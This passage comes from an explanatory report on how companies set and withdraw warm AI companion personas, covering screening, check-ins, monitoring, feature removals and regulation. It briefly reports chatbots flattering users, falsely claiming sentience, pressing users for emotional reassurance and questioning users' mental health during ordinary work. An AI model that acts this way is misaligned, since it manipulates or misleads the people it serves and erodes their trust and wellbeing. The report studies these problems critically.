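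The table shows the total welfare if the persona is off by default for flagged users and on by default for everyone else. The last two columns use the switching rates from the earlier examples. When the persona is off by default, 10% of harmed users turn it on in the baseline case and 60% do in the attraction case.

| Basis for the default | Nobody switches | Baseline | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
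| None (on for everyone) | +800 | +910 | +760 |
| Single risk factor | +920 | +1,018 | +658 |
| Test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity | +1,420 | +1,353 | +923 |
| Perfect prediction | +1,800 | +1,610 | +1,110 |

The accurate test clearly improves results in every column. The single risk factor helps slightly in the first two, but in the attraction case it is worse than no test, because many of the flagged users it was meant to protect turn the persona on anyway, while most of the 240 people it flagged by mistake never turn it on.

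### Privacy, fairness and mistaken protection

Prediction requires information that people may not want to give. OpenAI's age predictions draw on what people discuss with ChatGPT, and users can stop them by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults placed in the teen version objected less to the extra step than to being misclassified and having to give more personal details to correct the mistake.

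A prediction that someone is vulnerable would be more sensitive than a prediction of their age. It would also be harder to appeal, because no document can prove that someone won't become dependent on a chatbot the way a passport can prove that they're an adult. If users can easily change the setting, they don't have to prove anything. This also reduces stigma, since the company can say that the chatbot starts with a neutral tone without calling the user fragile. But the company shouldn't hide that it chose the setting based on a prediction about the user, who may otherwise mistake it for a neutral standard.

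If people can easily change the setting, they also have little reason to game the screen. If the company instead removes the persona from anyone who says they are lonely, people who want it will learn to say they aren't. If half of the 80 harmed users whom the accurate test would have flagged did this, the test's sensitivity would fall to 40%, and the total with nobody switching would drop from +1,420 to +1,020. The screen would then fail mainly among the people who wanted the persona most. Behaviour is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire, but collecting data on it requires more surveillance.

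A test that is equally accurate for two groups can still treat them unequally. If 20% of one group and 5% of the other are at risk, a flag is right 67% of the time in the first group but only 30% in the second, so a far larger share of the flagged people in the second group lose the persona unnecessarily. The abacavir test also flags some racial groups more often than others, because the variant is more common in them. That is easier to defend, since the variant is closely tied to the reaction. A persona test that relied on disability or living alone would often use a group's circumstances to estimate an individual's risk.

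The people a test flags by mistake may also be the ones who would benefit most from the persona. The example assumes that each of the 90 wrongly flagged users would gain 2 units from it, the same as everyone else. If lonely people are more likely to be flagged and also benefit more, the loss from removing the persona is larger. Removal prevents 800 units of harm, so it would do more harm than good if the wrongly flagged users would have gained more than about 9 units each. Until a trial measures both benefits and harms among flagged users, a company has much better reason to start them on a neutral tone they can change than to take the persona away.

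## What can regular check-ins detect, and can they do harm?

A company that can't predict whom a warm persona will harm can still look for signs of harm once people are using it. Regular check-ins suit harms that develop slowly. If a user sleeps a little less each month and gradually stops seeing friends, monthly questions may reveal the change before the damage is severe. They would come too late for harm that happens within a single conversation. Detecting a problem helps only if the user or the company can then act on it.

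There are four kinds of check-in. A break reminder suggests stopping after a long session. A "not human" reminder tells users that they are talking to software. A question about the user's life asks about things the company can't see, such as sleep. In silent monitoring, software searches conversations or usage records for worrying patterns without asking the user anything. Only questions and silent monitoring can detect harm. Reminders are meant to prevent it, and they also reach many people who are doing well.

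### What a check-in adds to the example

With the persona on by default, 855 of the users it helps and 80 of the users it harms keep it on, for a net total of +910. Suppose that benefits and harms build up evenly over time and that the company checks in with everyone a quarter of the way through. Anyone who turns the persona off then misses three-quarters of its effect, good or bad.

| Check-in | Harmed users who stop | Helped users who stop | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Total welfare |
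|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | +910 |
| Accurate | 70% | 10% | 420 | 128 | +1,202 |
| Inaccurate | 20% | 30% | 120 | 385 | +645 |

The inaccurate check-in is worse than no check-in because most of the users it stops were benefiting. A check-in helps here only if it stops harmed users at more than 2.1 times the rate at which it stops helped users.

The best time to ask depends on how quickly harm becomes visible. Suppose a check-in a tenth of the way through stops only 30% of harmed users because little has changed yet, while one at the halfway point stops 90%. If each also stops 10% of helped users, the early check-in adds 62 units and the halfway one adds 275, compared with 292 for the one a quarter of the way through.

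Good monitoring can also make a less cautious default acceptable. When harm counted three times as much as benefit, opt-in came first. Adding the accurate check-in would put active choice first with +520, ahead of on by default (+442) and opt-in (+357). With the inaccurate check-in, opt-in would still be best. A company that defends a risky default with check-ins therefore needs evidence that the check-ins are accurate.

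### Blood tests for clozapine

Doctors have long monitored patients so that dangerous but valuable treatments can stay available. Clozapine, for example, is an antipsychotic for people with severe schizophrenia who have not been helped by other drugs. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Regular blood tests can reveal the shortage early enough for doctors to pause or stop the drug.

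In the United States, a programme enforced these tests. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and pharmacies could not dispense clozapine until someone had reported the patient's blood results. According to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025), the regulator stopped expecting people to take part in February 2025 and formally removed the programme in June.

The FDA (2025) still recommends the blood tests and says that the risk never reaches zero. But it found that doctors understand the risk better than they did when it approved the drug in 1989, and concluded that the information supplied with the drug is now enough to manage that risk. Patients and caregivers had also told its advisers that the programme sometimes got in the way of treatment, which is a serious problem for patients who have already tried other drugs without success.

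A companion app that locked users out until they completed a wellbeing questionnaire would copy the part of the programme that the FDA dropped. The lockout could cut off an isolated person for missing a form, and it would encourage everyone else to rush through the questions.

Clozapine is also much easier to monitor than a persona. A blood count is objective, and doctors know what a dangerous result looks like. They also know to check most closely in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is greatest.

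### Questionnaires in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy is a closer comparison, since some clients get worse during treatment and no blood test can show it. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes a 45-item questionnaire about symptoms, relationships, and life at work and at home. Clients fill it in before each session, which takes about five minutes. Software compares their progress with that of similar past clients and alerts the therapist when someone is doing worse than expected.

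Therapists need help identifying clients who are likely to get worse. In one study, 40 therapists predicted which of their 550 clients would end treatment worse off than they began. Although they knew that about 8% were likely to, they named only three clients and were right about one. Forty clients got worse, and a statistical method had identified 36 of them.

However, many of the method's alerts must have been false alarms. Lambert estimates that 20% to 40% of clients go off track. At that rate, the software would have flagged 110 to 220 of the 550 clients, and only a sixth to a third of those flagged would have ended up worse off. This is acceptable in therapy because the usual response to an alert is a conversation about how things are going.

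The benefits look large in research by Lambert's own group, though Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system. Among off-track clients, 20.1% ended up worse off with ordinary therapy, compared with 5.5% when therapists received alerts and support tools. The share who did well rose from 22.3% to 55.5%. The support tools include a second questionnaire about problems such as weak motivation or a lack of friends, and suggestions for dealing with them. Clients who were making steady progress gained little from the monitoring.

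A broader analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), combined 58 studies of 21,699 patients and found much smaller effects. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall and by 0.17 among off-track patients. With feedback, 20.9% of patients dropped out, compared with 24.5% without it. 4.6% got worse with feedback and 5.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If Lambert's results held everywhere, that difference should have been about 3 to 6 percentage points.

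Part of the gap comes from differences in what therapists received. Among off-track patients, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations when therapists had support tools, 0.12 when they saw only how a patient compared with expected progress, and 0.04 when they saw only raw scores.

Monitoring may harm some people. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes studies of very severely ill patients, including people in hospital with personality disorders, in which feedback had no benefit and may sometimes have made things worse. It also cites research suggesting that alerts can demoralise clinicians who get no guidance on how to respond. Many clinicians ignore the results, and in one trial a third never opened a report.

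A chatbot user usually has no therapist to receive the alert. An app that shows people a falling wellbeing score and leaves them to deal with it resembles the raw-score systems, except that the person who is struggling gets the discouraging news directly.

### Do breaks help?

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT, asking users during long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. Counting how many people then close the app would not show whether the reminders help, because those people might have been about to stop anyway or might come back ten minutes later.

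There is better evidence on long breaks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general psychological wellbeing and working hours did not measurably change.

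The effect on loneliness was still there two weeks after the break ended, at 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. The one-day break for the comparison group was meant to reduce this problem.

The break's benefit is surprising because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. For people who use a chatbot for company, a break could do more good by sending them back to other people, or more harm by removing the only company they have, and the trial can't show which.

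If two weeks without any AI reduces loneliness by only a tenth of a standard deviation, a message that leads to a ten-minute pause will probably have no detectable effect on loneliness. The message may not even lead to a pause. In the one sec experiment, the reflection message didn't stop people from opening social media.

People may also stop noticing reminders. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser tool that shows warnings about AI risks inside ChatGPT and Claude. Participants saw the warnings for only about a week, so the researchers could not tell whether people would keep paying attention once the novelty wore off. They also declined to conclude that the warnings changed behaviour, since participants' tasks may have differed from week to week.

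Session length is a doubtful trigger. Zhao and colleagues found that the break did not reduce loneliness more for people who used AI for many hours a day than for lighter users, though it did help people with older accounts more.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some US states now require companion apps to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. In an opinion paper in February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against relying on these reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. Several studies show that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know the chatbot is not human. The laws are based on the assumption that people become attached because they lose sight of this.

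Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might even strengthen their attachment to it. In an interview in Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo explains that people often confide in a chatbot because they believe that, unlike a person, it won't judge or tease them. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener.

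The other danger is that a check-in may distress the user. Someone who feels that a chatbot is their only support may feel lonelier when reminded that nobody is there. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder that the companion can't be reached in this world could encourage a suicidal person to try to join it in another. They point to a young person who expressed a similar wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

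Evidence from ordinary chatbots supports the claim that people already know they are talking to an AI. In an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of people who saw no AI label said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. The same paper reports that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. People may respond more to a warning that tells them something new.

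The claim that reminders cause harm is much weaker. It rests on general research about confiding in others, users' accounts of sadness and a few tragic cases, not on a trial that compared users who got reminders with users who didn't. Users who say in a survey that a chatbot isn't a person may also lose sight of that during a late-night conversation, and some users may really be confused. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research on troubling cases in which chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of messages. A correction has some use in those conversations, though it would be better to stop the chatbot from claiming to be sentient.

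Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want research on when to send them and when to hold them back. They suspect that reminders are less risky in conversations that aren't emotional. A timer that goes off every few hours can't distinguish those conversations from emotional ones. A company could instead explain what the chatbot is before the first conversation, answer honestly whenever a user asks, and correct any user who seems to believe it is a person.

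### Satisfaction is the wrong thing to ask about

A company can most easily ask users whether they like its product, but their answers are weak evidence of whether it is good for them. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, analyses 36,027 messages from 52 of the Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. How much people liked the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing. People who talked about themselves negatively, dwelt on the same bad thoughts or expressed distress tended to like it more. A largely separate set of signs of distress was associated with falling self-esteem, worse social health and loneliness.

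With only 52 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak link between satisfaction and wellbeing. But even a correlation of 0.27 would mean that satisfaction accounts for about 7% of the differences in wellbeing. Similarly, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that chatting with a bot can feel good and still leave people lonelier.

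Asking people whether they are dependent has problems too. In Vecchione and colleagues' study of 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, many had started with work or school tasks and drifted into personal conversations without noticing. One realised this only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. Existing questionnaires may not solve the problem, since *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that they poorly matched participants' own sense of being dependent on AI.

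Questions about concrete events are safer because people can say how many nights they slept badly last week without having a theory about whether the chatbot contributed.

### Silent monitoring

Software that reads conversations doesn't depend on users noticing a problem or admitting to one. It is best at finding emergencies. *Confiding in AI* applied a test based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, to 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis. The test reliably caught replies that handled a crisis badly. It was inconsistent with the milder distress that can build up to a crisis, and it almost never flagged sycophancy.

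Slow harm is hard to find by judging one reply at a time, because each reply may be harmless. A kind answer to someone who has had a bad day is fine, but 200 such answers in a row may mean that the person has stopped telling friends about bad days. To detect this, software would have to compare a user's recent months with earlier ones. In the study of young adults, those who felt dependent differed from the others in how often they used chatbots, so frequency of use may be worth tracking.

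Patterns in the text are harder to interpret, because what looks like overreliance may be a sign that other support has failed. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which classifies signs of trouble in companion chats, describes a woman who had discussed the possible loss of her boyfriend with a chatbot and was sad to have nobody else to turn to. A monitor could reasonably flag that conversation, but the chatbot may not have caused her isolation, and taking it away would not give her someone to talk to. Vecchione and colleagues make the same point about people who can't afford therapy or don't want to burden their friends.

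False suspicion can itself do harm. In 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained about hidden reminders that the system inserted into long conversations, which included instructions to watch for symptoms such as mania or a loss of contact with reality. Some said that Claude had turned cold or started questioning their mental health while they were doing ordinary work. The complaints show that users notice when a chatbot's manner suddenly changes and that a hidden check can feel like an accusation, but they don't show how often Claude behaved this way or whether the reminders protected anyone.

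### What to ask, and when

For the warm persona, three questions would cover the most plausible harms. On how many nights in the past week did you sleep too little? On how many days did you spend time with someone in person? In the past month, did you try to use the persona less and find that you couldn't? Users should also answer the questions about sleep and company before their first conversation, because a change is better evidence of harm than a single bad answer. The company shouldn't ask how much people use the chatbot, because its own usage records are more accurate. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had taken the long break later reported using AI less than the comparison group did, but their ChatGPT records showed no clear difference.

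Check-in questions should appear on a plain screen rather than in the persona's voice. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions that express their own needs, including one that constantly asked a user to reassure it that she loved it. A user in that position may not feel free to tell the companion that it is keeping them awake.

A sensible schedule would be a check-in two weeks after the start, then monthly for six months, then every three months for as long as the person uses the chatbot. Clozapine becomes less risky with time, but a chatbot's social harm may grow with use, since longer-standing ChatGPT users gained the most from a break. A sharp rise in use should prompt an extra check-in.

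Frequent checks produce false alarms. If ordinary life gives 10% of unharmed users a bad result in any month, and the months are unrelated, 47% of them will have at least one bad result in six months. If most of those people then gave up the persona, the check-in would be the inaccurate one from the example. Waiting for two bad results in a row cuts the figure to about 5%, but leaves harmed users exposed for another month. Ordinary troubles often last longer than a month, so the true figure would be higher than 5%.

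The response should therefore start small.

| Answer | Response |
|---|---|
| Nothing has worsened | No message until the next check-in |
| Sleep or time with people has worsened once | Show the earlier and later answers, offer a time limit or a neutral tone, and ask again in two weeks |
| The same answer is still worse at the next check-in | Recommend a month with a neutral tone, which the user can accept or decline |
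| The user tried to cut down and couldn't | Offer to begin stepping down that day |
| The user mentions suicidal thoughts at any time | Offer immediate contact with a crisis service, and put off any change to the persona |

A company can estimate how many of its flags are due to the warm persona by asking the same questions of users randomly assigned a neutral tone. If 12% of people with the persona get worse, compared with 10% of those without it, the persona probably accounts for only about one flag in six. In the example, removing the persona from everyone flagged would do exactly as much harm as good at that rate, so the company should only recommend the change.

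### Stepping down

Suddenly removing a chatbot's persona can hurt users. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had relied on one chatbot for over a year and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it, knowing all along that it wasn't human. When an update made it more distant, this person felt rejected and manipulated, reacted as if grieving, and stopped using it entirely.

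A gentler method would tell users what is going to change and let them choose the pace, perhaps over two to four weeks. They should keep their conversation history. But gradually lowering the warmth would take a user who started at the warmest setting through the most engaging one, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trials. Cutting the time allowed each day first avoids this, and the tone can change once the persona has become a smaller part of the user's life.

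In the trial that UBC Psychology described, texting a person eased loneliness but a supportive chatbot did not, so the company could suggest that users fill the time by contacting a particular person, rather than offer them a calmer bot. A small request for advice may be reason enough to get in touch. For users who have nobody to contact, a local group or a helpline is a better suggestion than a reminder to see friends.

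The check-ins should continue for a month or two after the persona is turned off. If the user's sleep and time with other people have not improved, the persona may not have been the cause, and the user should be able to turn it back on.

Before relying on these check-ins, the company should test them on three randomly assigned groups. One would get the questions and the responses, one would get the questions with no response except in an emergency, and one would get neither. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether answering monthly questions about sleep changes people's habits by itself. All three groups should complete a separate survey at the end. De Jong and colleagues warn in their 2024 review that most studies of feedback in therapy measure its effect with the same questionnaire used to provide the feedback, and patients who have filled in a form many times may learn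 to give the answers others want.

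## What happened when companies changed or removed companion features?

A bad default is hard to reset once users have become attached to it. If a company switches off a warm persona a year after launch, it takes away something that some users rely on, whereas leaving it off at launch would only have withheld something they had never had.

In the running example, a user whom the persona helps misses out on 2 units of benefit if it never starts. If the company removes it halfway, that user loses only 1 unit but may also grieve. A user whom the persona harms avoids 10 units of harm if it never starts but only 5 if it stops halfway, and grief may cancel part of that gain.

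People can grieve even for a companion that was harming them. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news outlet, describes a woman surnamed Chen who modelled a chatbot on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to the chats, and they made her cling to the past. She still felt grief when the service closed.

### Replika's erotic role-play

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app without announcing it first, though users could still talk to their companions. The change affected a central part of many relationships, since roughly half of Replika's users had made their companion a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026).

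De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology. After the update, users reacted much as people do when they lose a partner, with mourning and worse mental health.

In March 2023, Luka partly reversed the change by restoring erotic role-play for people who had joined before February of that year, but not for newer users. This approach, called grandfathering, spares existing users a loss, but it also leaves the feature with the users most likely to be attached to it.

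### The replacement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had some warning that users would notice a personality change. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew it within days and acknowledged that changes to the model's default personality could be unsettling.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o. Many users objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and some called the new model cold or soulless. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026), but in early 2026 it announced that it would retire the model that February.

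The protest was only partly about attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a bond with GPT-4o in 402 of them (27%). Other users had built their work around the model and lost access to it without notice. Paying customers in particular objected to losing the right to choose their tools. The sample included only people who posted about the change, so it can't show how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model.

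Users also complained about how OpenAI handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme, and one theme covered how much notice users got, how fast the model was retired, whether the replacement was ready and whether old versions would stay available. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English, including one from a Japanese user who wrote that they had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

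It is hard to know how much weight a company should give to such protests. They show that removing GPT-4o hurt people, but not whether keeping it would have been better for them, since someone it had helped through a bad year would want it back and so would someone who had become dependent on it. One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model that responds well to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

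### Character.AI and its teenage users

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users. The company said that regulators had asked how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

Character.AI prepared users for the change much better than Luka or OpenAI had. It first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). It planned to lower that limit before their access ended on 25 November. It also announced the change in the app, on its blog and in user forums, and gave teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources.

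Some experts still thought this was too fast. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, the bioethicist Jodi Halpern welcomed the ban but warned that teenagers might feel as if a best friend had died. She asked California's health department to tell parents to watch for signs of trouble in the following weeks. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted a more gradual withdrawal, direct links to clinicians, and guidance to help parents recognise dependence.

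Many of the people who complained on Reddit said they were minors. Futurism's *Big Changes* reports that they blamed worried parents, the developers or other teenagers. Their distress doesn't show that the ban was a mistake, because any benefits to sleep, schoolwork or friendships would take longer to appear.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that the service would close if nobody made a suitable bid to keep it running. In the meantime, they could carry on chatting, export their data or delete their accounts.

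On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of accounts at 21 million. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

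According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), users' information will move with the platform when it is sold so that they keep their characters and chat histories. Adults' conversations will therefore pass to a new owner by default. Under-18s' accounts will not move, which protects teenagers' privacy, but they may lose any conversations they haven't exported.

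State attorneys general had asked for protection for minors and chat privacy. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported in November that the draft contract for the sale included none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. Chat history lets a relationship continue, but it also records what someone confided, so a company can't assume that every user wants it preserved.

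### Shutdowns in China

Several Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, closed companion services in 2026 to comply with rules that took effect on 15 July. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She did not get to say goodbye and cried for days.

Some users tried to recreate their companions by uploading old chats to other apps. ByteDance directed users to another of its apps, which offers AI characters and stories, but Li said it wasn't the same. Letting users export their chats is therefore only a partial remedy, because a different model may not behave like the old companion even with the whole history.

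### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan for an adult mode shows the advantage of deciding before launch. In October 2025 the company said it would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, provided it could keep minors out. It then repeatedly postponed the feature. In early September 2026 the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

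The delay means that adults who would have enjoyed or benefited from the feature go without it. But nobody has formed a relationship that depends on it, so OpenAI can still change its default, add friction or cancel it without taking anything away from users. OpenAI would lose much of that freedom within months of a launch.

### Thirty disruptions compared

Single cases can't show which aspects of a withdrawal make it worse, so *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. It covers 19 platforms, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

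| What changed | Example | Events |
|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model disappeared | The companion app Soulmate closed | 11 |
| Users could chat less or keep less history | Chai showed only the last 14 days of chat | 7 |
| The permitted topics or role-play narrowed | ChatGPT sent some sensitive conversations to other models | 5 |
| The underlying model changed | Character.AI introduced a new model | 4 |
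| One way of reaching the service ended | SpicyChat left Apple's App Store | 2 |
| A single feature disappeared | Replika removed erotic role-play | 1 |

In half of the 30 events, the company acted at least partly for safety or to comply with laws or other companies' rules. In 20, users got no adequate explanation beforehand. In 22, the company offered no practical help with the change, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund, a farewell conversation or mental health resources.

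To measure reactions, the researchers used 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 44 communities devoted to the affected platforms. The messages covered 19 of the events, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. Software trained on earlier Reddit posts estimated the share of each day's messages that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers used a word list to measure how intense and how positive the language of grief was.

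For each event, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

expected level = baseline + earlier trend + control communities + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards

The control communities discussed films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If anxiety rose there at the same time, the model attributed part of the rise on the companion forums to other causes. The researchers analysed all 19 events together to estimate how the jump varied with how the company made the change.

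After an average event, the odds that a message expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. The odds rose by 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress, and the language of grief became more intense. When something is rare, its odds and its share of messages change by nearly the same percentage, so if 1% of messages had expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, about 1.1% would have afterward.

The study compares events by four risk factors and does not rank the six types of change. Each percentage below is the difference in odds between events with a given factor and events without it.

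| Risk factor | Immediate difference | Difference over the next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The change removed or restricted something the relationship relied on | Suicidal expression +46%, loneliness +35%, stress +12%, depression +10% | Anxiety, depression and stress fell faster |
| The company gave no practical help | Loneliness +49%, depression +8%, grief more negative in tone | Loneliness and depression fell faster, but grief grew more intense |
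| The company gave inadequate notice | None detected | Depression rose by an extra 1.4% a day |
| The change affected a vulnerable group, such as children | None detected | None detected |

The strongest reactions therefore followed changes that interrupted users' relationships with the chatbot, whether or not the service stayed open. These included all five events that narrowed what people could discuss, even though users could still talk to the chatbot. Making a persona less warm could have a similar effect, even if the chatbot remained as useful as before.

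Much of the reaction may be short-lived. The extra loneliness after events without practical help shrank by 3.8% a day, and at that rate would disappear in about ten days. The effect of poor notice on depression grew instead, and would reach about 21% after two weeks, but that estimate is uncertain and its 95% interval includes zero.

These results describe only what people wrote. If upset users post more after a change and contented users post less, the share of distressed messages will rise even if nobody's health gets worse. Except for events in which people lost access entirely, the researchers included only changes that users had visibly complained about, so the average reaction to all changes is probably milder than the average reported here. The 95% interval for suicidal expression after an average event runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%.

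The comparisons between events are even weaker because there are only 19 of them. A company that offers exports and farewells may also handle a withdrawal better in other ways. The lack of a detected effect for vulnerable groups is poor evidence that children cope as well as adults, because few events specifically affected them.

### Letting users choose the personality

Many of the people who protested about GPT-4o wanted a choice of model. A menu of personalities partly meets that demand. OpenAI offered several preset personalities when it launched GPT-5, and ChatGPT now also has the Warmth menu. Such settings let a company give new users a more neutral default without changing the tone for anyone who has already picked a warmer one.

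But a menu still has a default, and how useful the menu is depends on how many people change that default. OpenAI can count them from its own records. More people would probably change the default if the company asked them to choose, as happened with time limits in the social media experiment.

A menu of personas also doesn't help users who prefer the warm persona even though it harms them. Nor can it preserve a particular companion indefinitely, because a "warm" setting on a new model may feel different from the same setting on the old one. Someone attached to GPT-4o could reasonably say that no setting on GPT-5 was a substitute.

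### How to withdraw a feature

Suppose the company in the running example learns halfway through the period that its warm persona is harming some users. By then, 855 helped users and 80 harmed users have it on. If it stays on, each helped user will gain 1 more unit of benefit, and each harmed user will suffer 5 more units of harm. Suppose also that removing it suddenly causes each user 1 unit of distress, and that notice and support reduce this to 0.2.

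| Action | Change in welfare for existing users |
|---|---|
| Remove it suddenly for everyone | −1,390 |
| Remove it for everyone, with notice and support | −642 |
| Keep it for existing users only | 0 |
| Keep it for existing users only, and check in with them | +243 |

In the last row, 90% of harmed users and 10% of helped users turn the persona off, with support, after the halfway check-in from the earlier example. Removing the persona from everyone, even with support, would be worthwhile only if each harmed user still had more than about 13 units to lose. These numbers are invented and count harm and benefit equally, but they show why it may be wrong to remove a feature from everyone even if the company shouldn't have launched it.

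Some experimental evidence supports giving users notice before a companion feature is changed or removed. Do and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew that an immersive AI conversation was about to end felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly, especially if they were more attached. Soulmate gave about a week's notice and Character.AI nearly four weeks, but neither case shows which is better, so the length is a matter of judgement. A month seems a sensible minimum for a companion that people use every day, unless the feature is putting people in immediate danger.

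The evidence for withdrawing a feature gradually is mainly expert opinion. Halpern and Torney both feared the effects of a rapid loss. Character.AI lowered its time limit gradually, but without a comparison group, so we can't tell whether this helped users. A company that has to withdraw a feature in stages could randomly assign users to a two-week or an eight-week taper and follow both groups for several months.

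**Export.** Practical help was associated with less loneliness in the Reddit study, but the researchers grouped exports with refunds, farewells and other measures, so it is unclear whether exports themselves helped. Exports are still worth offering because they cost companies little and leave the decision to the user. The file should include the companion's saved memories and description as well as the chats, in a format other apps can read. Users should also be able to delete the company's copy, particularly before a sale.

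Luka and OpenAI both restored a feature to some existing users after protests, which suggests that they would have done better to let those users keep it from the start. No trial has shown that this approach, called grandfathering, leaves users better off in the long run. It suits a feature that harms a minority slowly, provided the company keeps checking on the people who still have it. If a persona encourages self-harm, the company should instead stop that behaviour at once, but it can leave the companion's name, memories and ordinary conversation in place.

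## What do laws and developers' own rules require by default?

Laws and model developers' rules limit how companies can set a chatbot's defaults. Several American states and China now regulate AI companions, and the companies that train the underlying models publish rules for how those models should behave. For adults, the laws mostly require notices and a plan for emergencies, but for minors they increasingly dictate the settings.

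| Law | Default settings | Friction | Check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (since November 2025) | None | None | "Not human" notice at the start and every three hours, for all users |
| California SB 243 (since January 2026) | None | None | Break and "not human" reminder every three hours, for known minors |
| China's measures (since July 2026) | A restricted "minor mode"; no virtual partners for minors | Parental consent for under-14s; easy exit for everyone | Reminders for users who show signs of dependence |
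| New York S9051B (from January 2027) | Companion-like features off for minors and users of unknown age | Adults must pass an age check | None required, and some questions restricted |
| California SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | Memory and push notifications off and time limits on, for minors | Only a parent can change these settings | Usage reminders and repeated "not human" notices |

### California moves from reminders to settings

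California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243), signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it may apply to a general assistant not sold as a companion. The law exempts bots that only handle tasks such as customer service, along with some video-game characters and smart speakers.

If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The company may not let anyone use the chatbot unless the company has a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

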